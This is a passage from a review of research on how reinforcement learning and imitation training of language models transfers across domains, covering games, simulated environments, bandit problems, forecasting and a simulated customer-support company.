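They then joined environments together wherever the output of one could serve as the input of another. For example, one environment might sort a list and the next might add up every second number in it. In some of the combined tasks, the model isn't told the order of the steps and has to work it out. Combining the original 50 environments this way raised the average to 50.8, more than adding 250 separate ones had, so the model hadn't reached its limit at 50.4.

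Two larger models showed the same pattern. With all 300 environments and the same number of problems and training steps, combining tasks raised one model's average from 48.8 to 51.3 and the other's from 60.1 to 61.1. But combined tasks are longer and usually harder, so the gain may come partly from difficulty that better suits the models.

*CompoWorld* (2026) reports an even larger effect for models that learn by imitating worked examples. Two models each learned from 1,000 examples, drawn from the same number of environments. The model trained on combined environments scored 33.3 on a benchmark of automation tasks, while the model trained on separate environments scored 12.8. On a banking benchmark, they scored 17.5 and 9.6, and the model trained on separate environments did slightly worse than it had without this training. If running a company means using familiar skills together, these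 results suggest that developers should also train models on combinations of those skills.

The benefit of adding variety can also shrink faster for some kinds of variety than for others. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), a model plans delivery work in simulated cities and earns income for completed orders. The study kept the number of practice attempts at 2,400. Increasing the number of possible tasks in one city from 200 to 144,000 raised income by 47 percent, but the last 45-fold increase contributed only 11 percent. Going from one training city to eight raised income by 61 percent, and the final doubling, from four to eight, still added 14 percent.

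The model's size also sets a limit. In Agent-World, a model with 14 billion weights beat one with 8 billion by about 4 points on each of the three main benchmarks. But the larger model was probably not yet near its limit. Dong and colleagues found the environments where it did worst, generated harder tasks aimed at its mistakes, and trained it again. After two rounds, its score on the Postgres tasks had risen from 29.5 to 38.1 percent, though the extra training may explain some of that gain.

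## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

When a model trains in hundreds of environments at once, researchers can't easily tell which of them helped with a held-out task. They can isolate the effects of one domain, such as mathematics, by training a model only in that domain and testing it in others. The results range from large gains to large losses, depending on the training method as well as the subject.

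### Mathematics by imitation and by RL

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and tested them on other tasks, including coding, science questions, planning and following instructions. Some had improved at these tasks and others had got worse. The training method predicted the difference better than the model's size or design did. Reinforcement learning usually preserved or improved other abilities, while training models to imitate worked solutions often damaged them.

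Because the public models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had only been pre-trained. Using about 47,000 mathematics problems, they trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another with RL that scored only the final answer. The table gives average scores and transfer ratios.

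| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Ratio | Other language tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | | 45.7 | |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 21.1 | −1.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 0.8 | 53.2 | 0.3 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL model's other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

The high ratios for other reasoning depend heavily on one planning test, on which the untrained model scored only 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. A jump that large may mean that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required form, which almost any training would fix. Without that test, the ratio falls to 0.4 for RL and 0.04 for imitation. RL on mathematics still raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, whereas imitation lowered it to 21.9.

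Imitation does more damage than RL because it changes more of what a model writes. It raises the probability of every word in another model's solution, including that model's usual phrasing. In RL, the model being trained writes the solutions itself, so training mostly reinforces what it was already fairly likely to write.

Huan and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. On instruction-following tasks, the divergence from the original model was 0.02 for the RL model and 0.28 for a model that had imitated solutions written without long reasoning. In another comparison, they asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The RL model ranked its chosen words differently from the original model in 14 places, and the imitating model did so in 158. Many of those 158 were words like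 "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful for checking algebra but not for writing the email.

This explains the losses better than it explains the gains. A model that changes little will keep its old abilities, but the small change doesn't explain why practising mathematics made it better at coding.

### Which domains gain from practice elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, then tested them on all six: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does without running it. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose after training in other domains, but scores in the remaining three rose substantially only when the model had trained on that domain. The pattern was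 similar for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pre-training, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Training in another domain might then help a model use what it learned then. The evidence fits the coverage explanation of text prediction, and it suggests that such training would help less with a job that the pre-training text covers poorly. The researchers also cite experiments in which random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. So when a Qwen model gets better at mathematics after training on something else, that is only weak evidence that it learned a shared skill.

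Training in other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests far more than on hard ones, and scores on the hardest tests barely changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME, a demanding mathematics contest, but 9.2 points lower on a basic coding test, where its accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps.

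The main experiment may understate such losses, because the researchers reported each model's results from the point in training when its average score across the tests was highest. A developer who trained for longer, or tracked only the score on the practised domain, could cause larger losses.

Public models trained mainly on mathematics also did very badly on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Two such models with 7 billion weights scored 1.0 and 0.6 percent. A model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains, including these puzzles, scored 39.4 percent. The test gives partial credit, so scores this close to zero suggest the mathematics models often didn't produce a usable answer. They may have lacked practice with the format as well as the logic.

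### From games to reasoning problems

Games allow a stricter test of shared skills, since practising a game like Snake gives a model no direct practice at algebra. *SPIRAL* (2025) tests whether self-play on simple games where one side's gain is the other's loss improves a model's mathematical reasoning. In self-play, the model plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) used Snake and a game about rotated objects to train models that can process images. Their scores rose on visual mathematics problems and on questions from several academic subjects, although the training included no mathematics. The two games helped with different skills, and RL again worked better than imitation.

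*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compares games more directly with the usual training subjects. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. The games, presented as grids of text symbols, included mazes, dungeon exploration and simplified arcade games. The researchers then tested every copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection covering subjects such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

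| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Coding | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Practising games therefore helped at least as much as practising mathematics. But the lead of 1.2 points comes from one training run for each subject, and another run could reverse it. The games also had an advantage because they could generate new levels, while the mathematics training repeated the same 100 problems. When answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000, the mathematics model did best.

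Part of the improvement may come from finishing answers within the 32,000-token limit. The model hit that limit on 23 percent of its attempts before training on games and 7 percent after. Keeping answers within a limit is a useful general skill, but a more modest one than planning. Training on mathematics or code also made overlong answers less common.

The gains didn't extend to harder tasks. On recent mathematics contests, the average was 78.6 percent before training on games and 78.4 percent after. On two tests of repairing real software, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.9, and either change could be due to chance. The researchers measured progress by points in the games and by accuracy on the other tests, so a transfer ratio would mean little.

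Together, these studies strengthen the evidence that training on games can improve reasoning, but they used different games, models and tests, so they don't confirm one another's figures. Two results from different models conflict. According to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, an earlier study that used a set of games called lmgame-Bench found that RL on Sokoban improved a model's performance in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck. Researchers at Meta and several universities later trained a Llama model on Sokoban, and its WebShop score fell.

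### Four simulated worlds

That result comes from *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), in which Liu, Guan and colleagues used four environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. Besides Sokoban and the shop, they used ALFWorld, where the model does household chores by typing commands such as "open fridge", and SciWorld, where it runs experiments in a simulated laboratory.

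At first the model almost never succeeded in the laboratory, and RL alone didn't help. So before starting RL, Liu and colleagues had it imitate expert demonstrations of laboratory tasks, mixed with its own attempts at chores and shopping. The table gives success rates in percent. The transfer ratios use the average change across the other three environments.

| RL environment | Gain there | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory | Transfer ratio |
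|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| Household | +60.6 | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −0.11 |
| Shop | +28.7 | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 | −0.16 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 | −0.10 |
| Laboratory | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | | −0.11 |

All 12 scores outside the practised environment fell. The researchers ran each experiment three times, so one unlucky run can't explain the pattern.

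Both kinds of training lowered the model's success in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues point out that it did better there after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, than after training in the household, which is more realistic and uses commands similar to the laboratory's. But this advantage depended on when the researchers stopped training. After twice as many steps on Sokoban, the laboratory score fell to 9.7, about the same as after household training.

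Household training also produced a much larger gain in its own environment, which could explain why it lowered scores more elsewhere. Per point gained, household, Sokoban and laboratory training caused almost equal losses. The longer Sokoban run is a fairer comparison with household training because it produced a similar gain, raising the Sokoban score by 68 points. Its transfer ratio was −0.07, so on average it lowered other scores somewhat less than household training did.

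### How much there is to read and plan

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that would explain which environments did less harm. They settled on two:

- **State information richness** is how much information the model has to read at each step. They measured it by the average length of the description, which was about 3,100 characters for Sokoban and the shop, 2,900 for the laboratory and 1,600 for the household.
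- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a long plan. They measured it by the average number of steps in an attempt, and counted every failure as 50 steps. The averages were 44.0 for Sokoban, 43.5 for the laboratory, 42.0 for the household and 33.9 for the shop.

Sokoban and the laboratory scored fairly high on both properties and did the least harm to other abilities. The household gave the model little to read, and the shop required little planning. However, with only four environments, it is easy to find two properties that fit the results after seeing them. The planning measure also barely separates Sokoban from the household. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, not conclusive.

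One experiment tested the effect of reading more by adding irrelevant details to the environments. For example, a household description might mention that the wall was blue or that a monitor displayed a page from an online shop. The goals, actions and scoring stayed the same, and the details appeared in only about half the attempts. This should be harder for a model that has learned to react to a fixed pattern of text than for one that looks for the relevant facts and ignores the rest.

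Across two versions of the starting model, the extra details raised 11 of 15 scores in environments that the model hadn't practised. Three fell and one stayed the same. After shop training, household success was 25.8 percent with the details and 17.0 percent without them. This is much better evidence than the comparison of four environments, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the task the same. But the household score after shop training was the only one of the 15 that ended above its level before RL. In the other cases, the details at best made the drop smaller. The researchers also found that too much irrelevant text made the practised task too hard to learn.

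### Imitation beforehand and step-by-step reasoning

Earlier imitation also limited what the starting model lost in later training. One version of the model had imitated the mixture of laboratory, household and shop examples. The other skipped this stage and had only a short period of RL in the shop. After Sokoban training, shop success fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent in the first version and from 34.4 to 15.0 percent in the second.

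The protection covered only the environments in the mixture. Sokoban wasn't one of them, and imitation made that ability easier to lose. After shop training, Sokoban success fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent in the model that had imitated examples, but went from 12.5 to 12.8 percent in the model that hadn't. The household and shop examples were the model's own attempts, including failures, so exposure seems to have helped even without expert guidance. A developer could protect many abilities with a wide mixture of examples, but would have to know which abilities to include.

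Liu and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the model chose each action without first writing out its thoughts. This often made little difference in the practised environment, and sometimes improved the results there. Without written reasoning, one model's success rate rose from 73 to 77 percent in the household environment but fell from 15.2 to 0.8 percent in the shop environment. Another model gained 61 points on Sokoban without reasoning, compared with 36 points with it, but did worse in all three other environments.

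Writing out its reasoning may help a model learn a procedure that it can adapt, while direct practice teaches it to match situations to actions. But the researchers turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so some of the lower scores could come from facing an unfamiliar task without being able to think it through. Training one model with reasoning and another without, then letting both reason during the tests, would separate these effects.

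### A virtual computer

Training in one domain can slightly raise scores in others. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model with 124 billion weights to build small interactive web applications. Its success rate on their main test rose by 14.4 points. Its scores on five tests of other abilities, including code editing, long documents and mathematics, rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The transfer ratio was about 0.11.

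The widest gains come from an experiment that used the same tools in every test. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and Python. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to answer questions about documents such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. The documents were in files, sometimes mixed with unrelated ones, so the model had to search for the information it needed. The table shows its scores with and without the sandbox.

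| Test | Before, no sandbox | Before, sandbox | After, no sandbox | After, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 25.6 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 49.3 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Following instructions | 33.7 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.7 |

With the sandbox, all six scores rose, and the average gain was 10 points. Most of this improvement came from learning to use the sandbox. Before training, the model did worse with the sandbox than without it on four of the six tests. It also took an average of 24 turns, few of them useful, compared with 7 after training. The average gain was 5.7 points when measured from the model's better starting score on each test, with or without the sandbox. When the model was tested without the sandbox, its scores rose by an average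 of only 1.5 points.

The researchers also trained the same model in the sandbox on mathematics alone and on software repair alone, so we can calculate transfer ratios. For mathematics, the ratio was 0.30 when the model could use the sandbox in the tests and 0.05 when it couldn't. So the skill that carried over from mathematics to chemistry was probably in large part the ability to solve problems with a computer. For software repair, the ratio was only 0.03, even with the sandbox. Evidently, training with the same tools isn't enough for transfer if it doesn't teach the model to use them in ways that help elsewhere.

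A stronger model, which already knew how to use the sandbox, benefited less widely. Training on the document questions raised its score on long documents by 12.2 points, but raised its scores on the five other tests by an average of only 0.3 points. The long-document test most resembles the training, since both require finding information in files. If this pattern holds for larger models, practice that teaches a small model a widely useful skill may do little for a model that already has it.

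### What a realistic environment adds

Realism is useful when it gives a model practice with tools it will use later. A faithful copy of Excel can teach a model where to find a command, which should carry over to the real Excel. The sandbox experiment suggests that skill with a general tool, such as a command line, can help across many subjects. The simulated household resembled the laboratory more than the shop or Sokoban did, but training there lowered the laboratory score the most. Despite the similar setting and commands, the model didn't learn a procedure that worked in both places.

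A realistic company also contains a lot of irrelevant material, so a model working through the files of Cirrus Sleep, the fictional pillow maker, can't assume that every document is relevant. If Liu and colleagues are right about irrelevant detail, this clutter might help a model keep its skills in other settings. But their experiment used random remarks about the colour of a wall for a similar purpose, and those took almost no effort to produce. A developer may not need detailed salaries and office disputes to get the same benefit.

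To measure what realism contributes, researchers could build two versions of one task, such as setting prices for a year, with the same rules, number of steps and amount of text. One version would be set in a detailed chair company, and the other would use a plain table of numbers. Researchers could train one model on each version and test both in a different simulated business. The household and Sokoban also differ in their rules, number of steps and amount of text, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results came from realism.

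## Experiments that train models to make decisions

Most tasks in the experiments described so far had a right answer or a clear finish, such as a solved equation or a repaired program. A chief executive more often has to choose without enough information, while rivals, customers and staff make their own choices. Researchers have trained models on simplified versions of these decisions: games against other players, choices between trying something new and sticking with what works, forecasts, and customer support at an invented company. They mostly tested the models in other games and simulations, except in forecasting, where real events determine the scores.

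### Economic problems and unfamiliar games

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether solving written economics problems makes a model better at games against other players. They started with a reasoning model with 7 billion weights and collected 2,100 problems from the 15 categories that had been hardest for models. Some problems give a table of payoffs and require the model to identify the stable pair of choices. Others require it to judge whether the threat of punishment would sustain a long-running deal, or check for common biases, such as overvaluing a guaranteed reward.

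The researchers kept 300 problems for testing and gave the other 1,800 to a larger model, which solved 868 of them. The small model first imitated those 868 solutions, then practised on the 1,800 problems with RL. It solved 145 of the 300 test problems before training, 179 after imitation and 186 after RL. (The paper gives the last figure as 63 percent, but 186 out of 300 is 62 percent.)

The training didn't include playing any games. Afterward, Zhou and colleagues had the model play each of ten games against itself 20 times and counted how often it reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. The average rate rose from 59 to 69 percent. Most of the gain came from a few games. In one called Wait-Go, the model reached equilibrium 13 times out of 20, up from 5. In the game closest to a chief executive's job, in which two firms compete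 for a market, it reached equilibrium twice, down from three times.

Players can reach an equilibrium and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The equilibrium is therefore mutual betrayal, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The trained model reached this outcome in all 20 games, compared with 19 before training. A firm that depends on the same supplier for ten years would want its chief executive to find a way to cooperate.

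In a second test, the model played each of ten games ten times against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its win rate rose from 49 to 56 percent, which could easily be chance with so few matches. It won nine negotiations, up from seven, but still lost every match of nim, a game in which players take objects from piles and a simple arithmetic rule determines the winner.

Some of the training problems were about finding equilibria, so the subject of the tests wasn't new to the model. It did have to use what it had learned to choose moves instead of answering questions, and an executive needs to be able to apply knowledge in this way. But both final tests were simulated games with fixed rules.

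### Learning or earning

An executive also has to decide when to try something new. The simplest version of this decision is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. Suppose machine A pays $1 on 60 percent of pulls and machine B pays $1 on 40 percent. A player has 100 pulls and doesn't know the odds. The first pull of A pays nothing and the first pull of B pays $1. If the player then always chooses the machine with the better average so far, they will never return to A, because B's average can't fall to zero. They can expect to earn about $40, which is about $20 less than if they had always chosen A. This shortfall is called regret. Trying A again might waste a pull, but it is the only way to find out that A is better.

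A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each machine a score, which is its average payout plus a bonus for having been tried less often:

score = average + C × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of that machine, and C controls the size of the bonus. Suppose that after ten pulls, A has paid nothing in one pull and B has paid four times in nine. If C is 0.5, A's score is 0 + 0.76 = 0.76 and B's is 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.70, so the method pulls A next. Because t keeps growing, the method eventually tries every machine again.

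Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested whether a model could learn to explore from other kinds of task. Their method, PAPRIKA, used ten groups of tasks in which the model has to gather information before it can succeed, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, solving a murder mystery and diagnosing a customer's problem. The model, which had 8 billion weights, attempted most tasks 20 times. The researchers paired its best attempt, usually the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a worse one. They first trained the model to imitate the better attempts, then to make them more likely relative to the worse ones.

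After practising only the other nine task groups, the model identified the best bandit machine 62 percent of the time, up from 42 percent, which shows transfer to a new kind of task. But in this version of the problem, the model had a fixed number of pulls to find the best machine, and its earnings along the way didn't count. The test therefore measured how well the model learned, not how well it balanced learning against earning.

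Tajwar and colleagues repeated the test with other groups left out. The model improved on every group they report, but the gain was minimal on Mastermind, in which the player deduces a secret code from feedback on each guess. The training set included Wordle, which works in much the same way, so the small gain can't be explained simply by Mastermind being too different from the training tasks. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the training did no harm, but it also suggests that whatever the model learned about gathering information didn't help with ordinary questions. All the final tests were games, simulated conversations or written benchmarks.

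Later work has trained models to keep regret low, which does depend on earnings. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model makes many attempts at a decision problem, imitates the attempts with the least regret, and repeats the process. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what such training teaches by training models on bandits with five machines and 50 pulls, then testing them with 300 pulls. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion weights. The last column gives the share of games in which the player never chose the best machine again after pull 150.

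| Player | Pulls on the best machine | Games where it gave up on the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 63.1% | 0.0% |
| After RL on payouts | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| After RL on matching UCB's choices | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always choosing the best average so far | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The model trained to match UCB did better than UCB on average, but it gave up on the best machine twice as often. Chen and colleagues traced this to a changed version of the formula, which the model nearly always used in its written reasoning. In this version, a machine's bonus depended only on how often the model had tried that machine. Because the bonus didn't grow while the machine went untried, one bad early result could rule it out for good.

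This happened in only 6 of 64 games, compared with 3 for UCB, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, RL rewards a high average over thousands of games, and a model can get one by taking risks that occasionally ruin a game. An executive who drops a good product after one poor quarter can't average out the loss over thousands of other companies.

The trained models also handled different payouts, such as a switch from varying amounts to a win or loss. A model trained to imitate UCB's calculations was less reliable. After training only on wins and losses, it made mistakes with negative numbers, which it hadn't seen before. Chen and colleagues didn't test any of their models outside simulated bandits, so PAPRIKA remains the better evidence that exploration skills can transfer to new kinds of task.

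*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) has a model attempt the same task several times, reflecting on each attempt before the next, and rewards it for the whole series. A failed first attempt can therefore increase the reward if it reveals something useful. These models did better than models trained with ordinary RL on harder and previously unseen tasks. This is close to training a model to learn on the job, but it relies on repeated attempts at the same task, which an executive seldom gets.

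### Forecasts

Developers can penalize a model's forecasts by the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, called the Brier score, a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual estimate. Suppose it estimates that a rival has a 70 percent chance of launching a new chair this year. If it answers 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates and answers 0.9, its expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it hedges and answers 0.5, its expected penalty is also 0.25.

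Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this score as the reward for a model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and in some runs on another 100,000 questions that a program generated. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

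Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Because GRPO rescales reward differences by their spread, it penalizes a very wrong forecast little more than a slightly wrong one. Without any safeguards, 39 percent of the model's forecasts gave probabilities below 10 percent or above 90 percent. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the share of such forecasts fell to 8 percent.

The next table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. For example, if events rated at 80 percent happen 70 percent of the time, the gap is 0.1. Lower is better in both columns.

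| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After RL, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

After training, the model outperformed o1, which was probably much larger, but did not come close to the people betting on Polymarket. Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets using real prices and outcomes, and estimated that the model would have made a $52 profit by betting on every question, at a total cost of $433. Most of the profit came from questions where the market was almost evenly split.

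### Keeping the future out

Researchers train models on past events because waiting for new ones would take too long, but information about the outcomes can leak into the questions, the news or the model's pre-training text. A model can then score well by finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

Turtel and colleagues took three precautions with their test questions. Every forecast date came after the last training question had been settled, so nothing the model learned could reveal a test answer. They used only questions that were due to close before they assembled the data. Without this rule, a question such as whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030 would be in a 2025 dataset only if the company had already gone bankrupt. Finally, they had another model look for news that shouldn't have been available on the forecast date, and dropped the questions it flagged. During training,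 the model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because it memorised the outcomes when questions were repeated.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, avoided search engines because websites update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events. They used a fixed news archive instead, and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. Language models used about 248,000 articles to write questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. More than 40 percent of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, and training on questions with these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. The researchers rewrote or removed these questions, which left about 52,000 in total.

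These questions have no fixed list of answers, so the model gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. The score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one. With this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. This gives up little on hard questions, because a correct guess at 5 percent confidence scores only about 0.1. Chandak and colleagues added a point for every correct guess, whatever its stated probability. Stating its true confidence still gave the model the best expected score, but a correct guess now scored at least 1, and the "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

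They tested the resulting model, which has 8 billion weights, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, written from articles in news outlets they hadn't used in training. On the Brier-type score it beat GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size. The smaller model's forecasts about events as far ahead as 2028 also became more consistent with one another. For example, a consistent forecaster doesn't give an event a higher chance of happening by 2027 than by 2028. Consistency is useful for long-range planning, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

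The improvement in calibration carried over to other subjects without further training. The model's stated confidence became more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and other academic subjects. None of these tests involves predicting the future, so the model seems to have learned something general about judging how likely it is to be right. An executive could use that skill in almost any decision. But the tests were all written questions with known answers, and better calibration doesn't mean the model knew more of the answers.

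Transfer also failed between question formats, where we might expect it to be easy. Training only on the open questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Chandak and colleagues had to add 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training data to get good results on both formats.

In newer experiments, models do more of what a forecaster does. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training a model to research an event and forecast it on several dates, then scoring each forecast against the eventual outcome. This is more like following a price rise through months of sales reports than making a single prediction. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web for evidence, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored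 0.256 and cost about 20 times as much to run. The difference of 0.002 is too small to be meaningful on so few questions. If the score is calculated the same way as Turtel and colleagues' score, both models did slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

All these forecasting tests used real events rather than simulations. But the researchers ran them after the events, and no filter can guarantee that no answers leaked to the models. Live contests avoid that problem because nobody knows the answers yet. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), nobody had tested whether Chandak and colleagues' training would carry over to expert tournaments or to investing real money.

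### Training at a simulated company

Surge AI, which builds training environments, has published the most detailed test of training in a simulated company, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The model works in customer support for an online shop that sells computer parts. It can use 23 tools to search and change records of customers, orders, products and warranties. Some records are incomplete or have conflicting dates, and a search returns only ten results at a time, with no sign that there are more.

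In one task, the model had to check whether the parts in a customer's order fit together, recommend a replacement for any that didn't, and work out the new total. Experts wrote a rubric for each task. In training, the model's reward was the share of the rubric's criteria it met, as judged by another language model. To pass a test task, however, it had to meet all of them.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks, each used once. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks in the same company rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. They then tested it on three outside benchmarks. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks in 32 programs, such as grading students' assignments or managing servers. τ²-Bench simulates customer service conversations, and BFCL tests whether a model uses software functions correctly.

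Surge AI's later experiment used a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, and office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. The only account so far is Surge's own summary, though the company has promised a full paper. The table compares the gains in percentage points.

| Test | Gain from support training | Transfer ratio | Gain from office training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
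| New tasks of the trained kind | 11.4 | | 17.3 | |
| Toolathlon | 6.8 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 7.4 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| BFCL | 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

(The support experiment used only the retail part of τ²-Bench, and the BFCL figure is for tasks that require several functions at once. On BFCL's simpler tasks, the gain was 2.0 points.)

These ratios are higher than most in the earlier experiments, but some of the tests were similar to the training. The retail conversations in τ²-Bench are also about orders and refunds, and Surge named its office collection after Toolathlon, although the company says the two share no tasks. The gain on Toolathlon after support training is the most impressive, since server management has little to do with computer parts. Mehta and colleagues ran that test three times, and the number of tasks the model solved every time rose from 10 to 19.

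The training probably transferred a set of working habits. After support training, the model checked dates and other conditions more carefully and made more tool calls per task. In the office experiment, the original model often read all the right files but never wrote the requested document, whereas the trained model wrote it. These habits would help in most office work, including an executive's, but deciding what the company should do takes much more than that.

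Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to realistic, varied tasks and expert rubrics. They didn't train a model in a simpler version of the company, so they can't tell how much each of these contributed. Liu and colleagues concluded from their four environments that realism wasn't a main factor. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes training models in automatically generated environments based on business scenarios. The researchers report that this also improved results on outside tests, including mathematics, programming and tool use. In all this work, the final tests were benchmarks, with prepared tasks and no real customers.

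### From short tasks to longer ones

An executive's decisions take much longer to play out than any of these tasks, so it matters whether training on short tasks prepares a model for longer ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) tested this by joining simple school mathematics problems into chains, where the model needed the answer to each problem to solve the next. The first problem in one chain is to work out what someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The answer, $10, sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the answer to that sets the length of a letter in the third. The reward depended only on the final answer.

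The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing to train other copies on only single problems or only chains of five. The table shows accuracy in percent. None of the models was trained on chains of six or eight.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
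| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| One to five, in stages | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Practice on single problems barely helped with chains. If mistakes on individual steps were the only difficulty, the untrained model should have solved 0.828², or 69 percent, of the chains of two, but it solved 35 percent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks require skills that a model can't learn from short tasks, such as keeping track of earlier results.

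Training in stages improved those skills, and some of the improvement carried over to longer chains. Even with 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original did, so training had done more than make it consistent at what it could already do. But the gains were very small. The trained model solved only 2.2 percent of chains of eight, whereas its 86 percent accuracy on single problems would give about 30 percent if its mistakes were independent.

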